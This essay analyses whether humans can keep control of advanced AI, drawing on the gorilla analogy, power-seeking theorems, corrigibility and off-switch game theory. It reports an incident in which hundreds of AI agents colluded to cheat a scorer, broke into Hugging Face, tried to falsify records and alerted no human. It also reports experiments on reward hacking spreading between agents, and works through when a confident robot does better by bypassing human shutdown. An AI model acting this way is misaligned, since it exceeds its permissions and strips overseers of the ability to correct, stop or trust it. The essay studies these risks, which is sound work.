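The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do when given a task, from its power, meaning how much it can change in the world. Power also depends on money, access, legal standing and other people's cooperation. The best chess programs can beat any human player, for example, but they control nothing outside the game. If a system can have capability without power, the premise that control follows capability needs a separate argument.

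Human history supports the distinction between capability and power, since people had roughly their present brains long before they dominated the planet. But once they had accumulated enough knowledge, they gained power over other species, and gorillas could not prevent it.

Experts disagree about whether the gap between capability and power will close for AI, and about who would benefit if it did. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion into three camps:

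- Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large share of human tasks without overturning the economic and political order. Even those who foresee almost complete automation expect people to remain as owners and consumers.
- Adherents of the dominance doctrine think that capability will turn into overwhelming power, which will belong to whoever builds sufficiently advanced AI first, because the operators will keep control of their system.
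- Adherents of the extinction doctrine also expect overwhelming power, but they think that the operators will lose control of it.

The boundaries between the camps are loose, and many experts don't commit to one. Still, the grouping shows that more capable machines could shift power without any machine being in charge. If the dominance doctrine is right, most people would lose control to other people who own better machines.

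The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people give capable AI systems power because access makes those systems more useful. An agent that books travel needs a way to pay, and an agent that maintains software needs permission to change it. A chess program has no power partly because nobody gains anything by giving it a bank account. Capability and power are distinct, but the difference protects people only while they limit the access they give and can withdraw it.

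### When the weaker party is in charge

Less capable parties direct more capable ones all the time. A hospital's board may have no member who can perform heart surgery, yet the surgeons work within its budget and rules. The board stays in charge because it can dismiss surgeons, the courts will back the dismissals, and surgeons need their salaries and reputations. It can also ask another surgeon for a second opinion, and its members understand enough to notice when too many patients die.

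Only some of this would carry over to AI. A machine needs no salary and has no career to protect, unless its developers build in something that plays the same role. Dismissal carries over only if people can, in practice, switch the system off or replace it, which is the subject of the third support.

Second opinions carry over better to machines. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and well-known AI optimist, relies on a similar idea. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), he expects each person to have an AI assistant that is at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them and that blocks such attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. This works to the extent that the assistant is loyal to its user and does not share the attacker's blind spots.

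A board can also judge its experts because both are adult humans with similar brains, so the gap between them is small. Hinton expects a much larger gap with superintelligence. His interviewer, Steven Bartlett, mentioned that his French bulldog had no idea where he had gone that morning, and Hinton said the gap would be like that. People may still be able to judge some results, because a proof is far easier to check than to find. Advice on economic policy is harder to judge, because the results take years to appear and could have many causes.

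Hinton also described a company with a "very dumb" chief executive, probably the son of the previous one, and a very smart assistant. The chief executive suggests what the company should do, the assistant makes it work, and he feels great. Hinton said that the chief executive is not really in control, and then that in some sense he is. Chin and colleagues' definition helps separate the two senses. The chief executive sets goals and reliably achieves them, so judged by results he has control. But he has no independent way to check the assistant's work and couldn't manage if she stopped cooperating. He has control only as long as she lets him, and in Hinton's bad version of the story she asks herself why the company needs him.

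Hinton places most hope in the example of a mother and her baby. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his speech at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, where he called it the only known case of a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. Boards are a counterexample if any difference in expertise counts, but his claim is more plausible for a gap as wide as the one he has in mind. The baby has no money, law or strength on its side, but it gets its way because its mother cares about it. Hinton attributes this to evolution, which made its crying unbearable to her. He therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", and he thinks that most AI systems with them would not want to lose them.

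The example of mothers would carry over to machines only if developers could build maternal care into them, and Hinton doesn't claim that they can. In the June interview he said the effort might be hopeless but it would be crazy not to try. Bartlett objected that not all mothers respond this way, and Hinton agreed that bad things happen when they don't.

A baby's control is also very limited. It can get food and comfort, but its mother decides where the family lives and what the baby may put in its mouth. She expects it to take over these decisions when it grows up, but nothing in Hinton's proposal provides for that. People in the baby's position might be safe and well looked after, but they would not be deciding their own future. Hinton's example shows how humans might survive beside superintelligence, but gives much less reason to think they would stay in control.

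### Gorillas did not design humans

The most important difference between the two cases is that people build AI systems and can choose what to build, whereas gorillas had no influence on how human beings turned out. Hinton attributes this objection to LeCun, summarising his view as "We build these things, we're always going to be in control". Developers can test a system before they release it, restrict what it can reach, and retrain it if they dislike the result. Russell similarly thinks the arrival of superintelligent AI would resemble that of a superior alien civilisation in many ways, except that people have some say over AI.

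How much the difference helps depends on whether designers get what they intend. Developers train a modern AI system on examples and feedback, then test the result, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Ngo argues that human desires are too complex and nuanced for existing methods to instil reliably. Carlsmith makes the same point when he jokes that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, since inventors can lose control of something they made on purpose.

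Commercial pressure also affects which designs people choose. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton complains companies are competing to make the smartest possible AI, while hardly anyone is putting much effort into making AI that cares about people. Hinton compares this with human evolution, in which competition between groups rewarded loyalty to one's own group and nastiness to others. If he is right about the incentives, people could collectively choose designs that no single company feels free to choose alone.

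Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and prominent pessimist, argues that good design could never be enough. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. To guarantee safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it that way for a hundred years or more, while the system modified itself. This is a persuasive argument that safety can't be guaranteed, but people have no guarantees about nuclear weapons or governments either, and they live with both by catching failures early and recovering from them. Yampolskiy replies that nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures emerging at each stage as they have for earlier technologies.

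Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about the current state of AI and both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. The study used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests are not a representative sample of experts. In the debates it covered, opposing sides rarely disagreed about present facts. If that holds more widely, evidence about how AI failures unfold and how often people reverse them could settle the question of design, but another benchmark result will not.

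The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the comparison with species for a different reason. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that developers are creating only "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings, not beings themselves. That may be a good reason not to call AI a species, but none of the three premises is about experience or understanding, and a chess program can win without either. Marcus's objection matters more to whether machines can have aims of their own.

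### What the argument establishes

For as long as people have had machines, human superiority has guaranteed control without the other supports. An owner could always out-think a tool, so it didn't matter much whether anybody was watching it or whether the law about it was clear. The species argument shows that this guarantee will lapse if AI surpasses people in the abilities that made them dominant, and in mathematics people can no longer count on out-thinking AI. Without the guarantee, human control would depend on whether machines have aims that conflict with ours, whether people can stop them, and what access people have given them.

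The gorilla problem doesn't show that machines will take over. It is a single precedent, and it differs from AI in ways that could change the outcome, above all because people decide how to build AI systems and what to connect them to. Hinton often puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, but he said in 2025 that this was "just gut". He calls both LeCun's optimism and Yudkowsky's certainty of disaster extreme. The comparison with gorillas can't be used to choose a number between those extremes, because it gives no information about how fast AI will improve or how well people will respond.

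Ngo borrows a comparison from Russell to explain why an uncertain argument can still deserve attention. Suppose a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century. People would be foolish not to prepare, even though they might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile. Ngo also warns against pushing this reasoning too far. He thinks that if the probability of an AI catastrophe were much less than 1%, the arguments would probably contain some basic confusion, which researchers should clear up before trying to make AI safer.

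## Would a machine want control?

Most people think of machines, such as dishwashers and chess programs, as having no aims of their own. If machines stay like this however capable they become, a machine that could take control would have no reason to try. This second support could therefore protect human control even after people stop being the most capable beings on Earth.

### Intelligence without ambition

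Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun defend the common view in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Among our primate ancestors, cleverness helped individuals gain rank and have offspring. But intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it to pursue a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. Horns also help an animal dominate others without making it want to. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had one. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun expect their intelligence to serve whatever goals people set.

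Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking goes with testosterone rather than intelligence, since the sexes differ much more in ambition than in intelligence. They find support in other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, who compete for mates, often fight for dominance. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though competing males sometimes fight.

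This is a good argument against assuming that a clever machine must be ambitious. But instinct isn't the only reason to seek power. People have no instinct for money but pursue it because it is useful for almost everything else. The argument also depends on people being able to give a machine exactly the goals they intend.

Some sceptics go further and doubt that machines can have aims at all. Gary Marcus's description of chatbots as "interactive fiction" suggests this view, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says it is fair to ask why an intelligent system would need desires, since most technology has them only in a loose, metaphorical sense. That loose sense is enough for questions of control. Even a thermostat has a target, whether or not it feels anything. An AI agent has an aim in this sense if it steers towards some outcome and tries another route when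 the first one fails, which observers can check from its behaviour.

### Why many goals lead to the same means

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with many other goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would share several instrumental goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea from 2012. Both expected an advanced agent to protect its own existence, keep its goals unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources, all as a means to its other goals.

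In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell used this argument to answer LeCun, who had said that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied that self-preservation would appear anyway as a subgoal of whatever objective people did build in, because "it’s hard to achieve objectives if you’re dead".

Russell agrees with LeCun that intelligence doesn't supply goals, and observes that making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. But LeCun infers that a machine will have only the goals people give it, while Russell infers that almost any goal will lead it to adopt others.

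The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pushed this to an extreme by imagining a machine that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the planet, including everybody on it, into computing hardware. The hypothesis was proved in November 2026 without anything like this happening. So a difficult goal isn't enough to produce Minsky's result. The machine would also need to pursue the goal without limit and have the means to seize the planet.

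### A choice with four endings

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn the informal argument into mathematics. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and represent the agent's goal by attaching a reward to each state. They hold the world fixed, vary the rewards, and ask which actions are best for most of the possible goals.

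A small case shows the idea. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to a single final state, or stay on and then choose one of three other final states. Give each of the four a value, drawn independently at random from the same distribution, and ignore ties. Each is then equally likely to have the highest value, so:

- chance that shutting down is best = 1/4
- chance that staying on is best = 3/4

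With *n* other final states instead of three, the chance that staying on is best is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% if *n* is 99. Even though nobody gave this agent a fear of death, staying on is usually best because shutdown is only one of several possible final states.

The published theorem starts from any set of rewards, without random draws, and counts the ways of rearranging them among the states. Four different values can be arranged among four states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest value in six of these, and another state does in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In Pac-Man, for example, most possible ways of scoring make it best not to die right away, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

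They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power of a state = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V* − R]

V* is the total reward the agent can collect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible, and R is the reward for the state, which the agent can no longer change. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible goals. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state in the small case has a power of 1/2. The state in which the agent is still on and about to choose has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

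The theorem covers agents that act optimally in a finite world whose current state they can see. Real systems rarely act optimally, even when they outperform people. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture, without proof, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense would disempower anyone.

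### Keeping options open is not a drive for power

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires would be a random draw, but still finds much less reason than Omohundro and Bostrom did to expect it to seek control. In any single decision between two options, however complex, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. The small case gives a different answer only because the agent chooses among the three endings itself. If the ending were random, staying on would be worth the average of the three values, and the agent would prefer it to shutdown only half the time (assuming, as Gallow does, that values are spread symmetrically around their average).

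This analysis supports only three biases. Agents with random desires somewhat favour options that leave less to chance, options that preserve their current desires, and options that give them more choices later. Even the bias towards more choices is not an instinct for survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. More possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it will usually play, despite the one-in-six risk of death in each round.

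The second bias is the closest to Bostrom's list, because an agent that protects its desires might resist people who try to change them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue, however, that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the method of counting states. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that an agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten final states and staying out of it had three, the method used above would imply that an agent with random goals prefers Dreamland in 10 cases out of 13. People could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Anyone who objects that no sensible agent would treat ten ways of counting sheep as ten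 different prizes accepts that the number of states does not settle what an agent will do. The argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

Thorstad's most important objection is that training doesn't assign values at random. Gallow calls a similar worry fair but sets it aside. Thorstad asks readers to consider someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. The options include many ways to harm her and only one way to help, so most rearrangements of that person's values would favour a crime. But the person isn't kind by luck, because upbringing and moral learning don't rearrange values at random. Thorstad argues that an AI system that learns its values from reasonably well-chosen training doesn't avoid terrible values by luck either.

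Thorstad also distinguishes finding power useful from being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Someone arguing that AI would disempower humanity would have to show that it cares too little about the consequences to be deterred by them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take a similar middle position. They compare AI systems with states, which may seek power without wanting to destroy every competitor, partly because they may place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

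Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They grant that designers try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad describes several cases where simple systems learned something their designers didn't want. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests.

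Thorstad doubts that mistakes like these will grow into catastrophes, because language models understand what people mean far better than those simple systems did. To illustrate, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

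Most of these objections succeed against the claim that capable machines will seek to rule by default. They do less for the second support, the belief that machines have no aims of their own. Thorstad asks whether AI would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he says it would not be surprising if AI agents were misaligned to some degree. The second support needs a stronger argument, because an agent can work against its users without wanting to rule them. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also weak evidence of what it will do when something blocks it from getting a good score.

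### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents met such an obstacle in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and was told that no other approach would count. Many of the tasks, roughly 30 to 40% by the test creators' estimate, were impossible because the weakness didn't offer a way in.

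METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. On 11 July some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They reached private databases there before Hugging Face shut them out two days later.

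METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 of them mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score them. Of the 100, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in solutions or other agents' work, 66 in shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 in helping their peers. The agents had already worked out the answers that the test expected, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by handing in those answers.

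OpenAI had not given these agents the goal of breaking into another company. They adopted it as a means to a good score, and they gathered access and login details along the way in case they proved useful. That is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted about resources, but the concern for survival they predicted was much weaker. Some agents accepted experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, or crash them, because the results would help the others. One reasoned that the sacrifice made sense because what it stood to gain was "already near zero". Zador and LeCun therefore seem right that AI has no animal instinct for survival, but the lack of one did not keep these agents under control.

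The incident also weakens the argument from moral understanding that Thorstad had published a month earlier, because agents that saw a problem with the attack usually took part anyway. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. In rare cases they acted on these concerns. One refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, and the agent that had proposed it gave up the idea. But another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." None of them tried to alert a human, and some worked on ways to falsify the records by which they expected to be judged.

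METR's figures on motives should be treated with some caution, because AI agents did the classification and the investigators had no time to check it closely. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had presented its findings misleadingly. Most of the other attackers were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI said it had not intended to release. METR understood that nobody had built that model to misbehave. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot. It is one extreme case, in which very persistent agents faced many impossible tasks, so it doesn't show how often ordinary agents behave this way.

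### How cheating spreads

Controlled experiments can show what conditions bring out such behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 of them with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could be honest and either submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code specially to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

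When agents based on one of OpenAI's models worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, while the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, "code passing the visible tests would be accepted." When single agents saw that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. Only 4 out of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was absent.

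Other agents' behaviour had a much bigger effect. Among agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats in one experiment, 34% of the agents who saw them cheated.

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance when explaining their choice. The cheat may also show them a method that works. The evidence supports both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so approval matters. But most agents still copied the method after being told that an audit had rejected it.

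Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from a single agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, one planted agent cheated in every round, and the record didn't mark any work as accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share was 12% at that point instead of 30%.

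The habit also carried over to new problems in some cases. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference almost disappeared. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

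One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, behaved quite differently. It never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests differences in training may partly explain this. But he also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than an OpenAI model did, so good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another.

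### Aims that nobody chose

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The models' internal settings stayed fixed throughout, so the experiments show how a situation brings out an existing tendency but can't show how training produced it. METR's investigation also didn't cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to study this after such incidents and ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it emerged suddenly.

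Until somebody does this work, the most likely explanation is that the way developers choose and reward models makes them likely to seek a good score by any means, though nobody chose that aim. Developers reward models for passing tests because they want models that do tasks well, and the two usually go together. A model can learn to steer towards either, and training rewards both alike until they diverge, as they did in ExploitGym's impossible tasks and Vaid's faulty tests. Earlier research that Vaid cites found that reward hacking learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones.

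People can therefore no longer assume that machines' aims won't conflict with their own. Trained agents develop aims that conflict with people's in at least some conditions, even though they did not evolve by natural selection. There is still no good evidence that current systems want control for its own sake, and the good conduct of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that training can make conflict rarer.

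How much control a machine would find useful depends on the size of its goal. Ngo was least confident that AI would pursue large-scale goals, and the July agents don't show whether it would, since each was trying to pass a single test within a few days. Yet even that goal led hundreds of them to get into another company's servers. An agent whose job was to raise a firm's profits over several years would have more uses for money and access, and more to lose from a shutdown. Businesses have good reasons to want agents that can do such jobs.

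## Could people still switch the machines off?

If machines can end up with aims that conflict with people's, the next protection is the off switch. Russell says that "we can always just switch it off" is perhaps the most common reply AI researchers give to worries about superintelligence. It is a sensible reply, because when engineers find a fault in an ordinary program, they stop it and change it however they like. But Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments needs more than a switch. It works only if:

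- somebody notices the problem while there is still time to act
- that person has the authority to stop the machine, or can quickly find someone who does
- the switch reaches every copy
- the machine doesn't resist
- people can bear the cost of doing without it

Anyone who turns off a kettle meets all five conditions without thinking about them. With a large AI system, each condition can fail separately, and one failure may be enough to keep the system running.

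### Noticing in time

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. Many of his contemporaries relied on that assumption to dismiss Butler's warning. Wiener's argument requires only that machines be faster than people, not cleverer. A car may hit a wall before its driver can react and stop it. Similarly, a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, when it is too late for criticism to prevent the damage.

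People can have a switch that works and still lack the information to use it. Wiener compared this with ataxia, a condition in which a patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but can't stand, because the body no longer senses its own position. If a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

The delay can last months. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner finds out too late even though everything in the factory happens slowly enough for a person to see.

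Engineers can partly solve the problem of speed by letting one machine stop another. A fuse cuts off a faulty appliance faster than any person could. Developers can similarly fit an AI system with tripwires that halt it when it does something forbidden. But Conitzer (2026) argues in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that people may not know what should trigger the tripwires, especially if the AI is trying to avoid detection. A fuse has to respond to only one danger, too much current, which engineers knew about in advance.

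Identifying the cause can also take time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, a US research organisation, ran four times. Participants played senior officials advising the US President during a worldwide cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, set about a week after the first, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The designers chose that interval, so it doesn't show how long a real investigation would take. But it is a reasonable assumption, since the first signs could equally point to criminals or a hostile state. Officials who think they face a foreign government won't begin by switching off their own country's AI.

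Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere effectively with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not a "colorful imitation" of it. A good off switch makes mistakes about a machine's aims less dangerous, so the less people can rely on the switch, the more they depend on having got the aims right.

### Authority and reach

The person who notices a problem often can't order a shutdown. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who "we" are and how we would agree to do it. An engineer may need a manager's approval to take down a product with millions of customers. A company can stop its own servers but not a competitor's, and a government can give orders only within its own territory.

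People with authority also put off using it. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes a rocket that stood outdoors while a storm developed. Moving it inside would have caused a long delay, and the danger was still uncertain, so the decision makers kept persuading themselves that the forecast was acceptable. By the time a hurricane was plainly on its way, they could no longer move the rocket.

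The same essay asks what an engineer at OpenAI would have to do if GPT-4, a model the company released in 2023, went rogue. The company would have to turn off both ChatGPT and several services through which other businesses used the model, across multiple data centres. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but that no red button exists and the strongest systems run across many computers. That makes a shutdown slow and complicated, but a company that controls all those computers can still carry one out.

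Shutdown becomes harder if copies are running on computers that the company doesn't control. *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that the operators of a superintelligent AI might discover an escape only after it had code running elsewhere on the internet, or in a country unwilling to help. The argument assumes a very capable system and poor security. People can improve security, so the argument supports guarding models closely but doesn't prove that shutdown must fail.

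If guarding fails, the remaining options are drastic. Vermeer, a RAND researcher, examined three ways the United States could in theory act alone and at short notice against a rogue AI spread around the world. It could detonate a nuclear weapon at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. It could also try to shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. All three had a mixed chance of success and a serious risk of collateral damage. Stopping a model in one company's data centres does far less damage, so the off switch is most useful early, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

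### When a machine gains from its own off switch

Even if people notice in time, have the authority and can reach every copy, the machine might still stop them. Russell argues that a superintelligent machine would have anticipated the off switch and taken steps against it, and that people could no more switch it off than they could beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. Wiener saw a similar conflict in slavery. Owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought many clever Greek slaves must have dominated less intelligent Roman masters.

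Russell's prediction concerns a machine that never doubts its fixed objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, analyzes what changes when the machine is unsure. Its model has one person and one robot. The robot aims to do what is good for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It moves first, and it can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

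Suppose the robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the person always judges correctly, the three choices have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by deferring because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. That choice gives the robot information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person decides rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. Even a robot that is 95% sure of its plan does better to defer, which is then worth 9.5, compared with 8.5 for acting at once.

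People make mistakes, though. Suppose the person errs one time in five, whether the action is good or bad, and the robot is 95% sure that it is good:

- acting at once: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5
- deferring: 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.05 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.4

Now the robot does better by bypassing the person. If it waits, the person blocks a good action 19% of the time and catches a bad one only 4% of the time. The bad outcome is twice as large as the good one, but the person prevents it too rarely to make up for the good actions lost.

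| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a person who is always right | Deferring to a person who errs one time in five | Deferring is best if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 | 43% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 9.5% of the time |

The more confident a robot is, therefore, the less human error it will tolerate before it stops deferring to people. If it were certain, it would defer only to a person who never made a mistake. This isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is that the machine itself judges who is competent to switch it off. A machine that overrates itself, or underrates the people around it, would deny competent adults that control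 too.

Greater capability could make this problem worse. If machines come to judge most things better than people do, a machine that estimates human error accurately will have less reason to wait. Doubt about what people want preserves the incentive to wait, and a machine can be brilliant at engineering and still have good reason for that doubt. Designers could therefore try to keep their machines uncertain. In the model, however, a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants produces less value for the person, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. A company competing for customers would therefore be tempted to make its systems more confident.

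The result rests on several assumptions. The most demanding is that the robot is already trying to do what is good for the person. Building such a robot is a difficult open problem, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out. A machine that only pursues a good score, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, gets no such benefit from being switched off. The person must also be the robot's only source of information about the goal. Otherwise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. Finally, the person and the robot must know similar things about the situation. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even a well-aligned agent to resist shutdown. If the robot knows something that the person doesn't, it learns less from the person's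 decision.

### Building in acceptance

If designers can't be sure that a machine shares people's aims, they might try to make it accept correction whatever its aims are. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) named this property in *Corrigibility*. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even when it creates new systems or modifies itself.

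To see how hard this is, they studied a single shutdown button and asked what goal would make an agent treat it properly. They wanted a goal that would:

1. make the agent shut down when someone presses the button
2. give it no reason to prevent the press
3. give it no reason to cause the press
4. lead it to build other agents only if they obey the button too
5. otherwise leave it pursuing its normal task

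Soares and colleagues reject the idea of adding a penalty for interfering with the button, because an agent that would gain from interfering then has a reason to search for a method the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A sensible engineer would redesign the toaster instead.

Another approach is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 and the agent expects a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 2, leaving the button alone is worth 6 on average. Blocking it, with a penalty of 1, is worth 9, so the agent blocks it. If shutdown is worth 15, leaving the button alone is worth 12.5, and the agent gains by getting someone to press it. Soares and colleagues warn that such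 an agent might deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing the button. Only a reward equal to the value of carrying on removes both incentives, and that value changes as the agent's prospects change.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) begins with a person holding a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The AI could respond by taking control of the detonator or the person. Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford, proposed making the AI indifferent to being stopped. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that is shut down receives compensation that always equals what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button.

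They prove that this agent shuts down on command and won't give up anything to change the chance that someone presses the shutdown button. But it fails in other ways. For example, if it writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site, it won't make any effort to ensure that the machinery also stops when someone presses the button, because the compensation cancels any penalty for leaving the machinery running.

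The other failure involves a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The compensation for a press is then also 10, so the agent expects 10 either way and gains by arranging its own shutdown after bad luck. In a more serious setting, the agent might take wild gambles and count on the compensation for shutdown to cover the losses.

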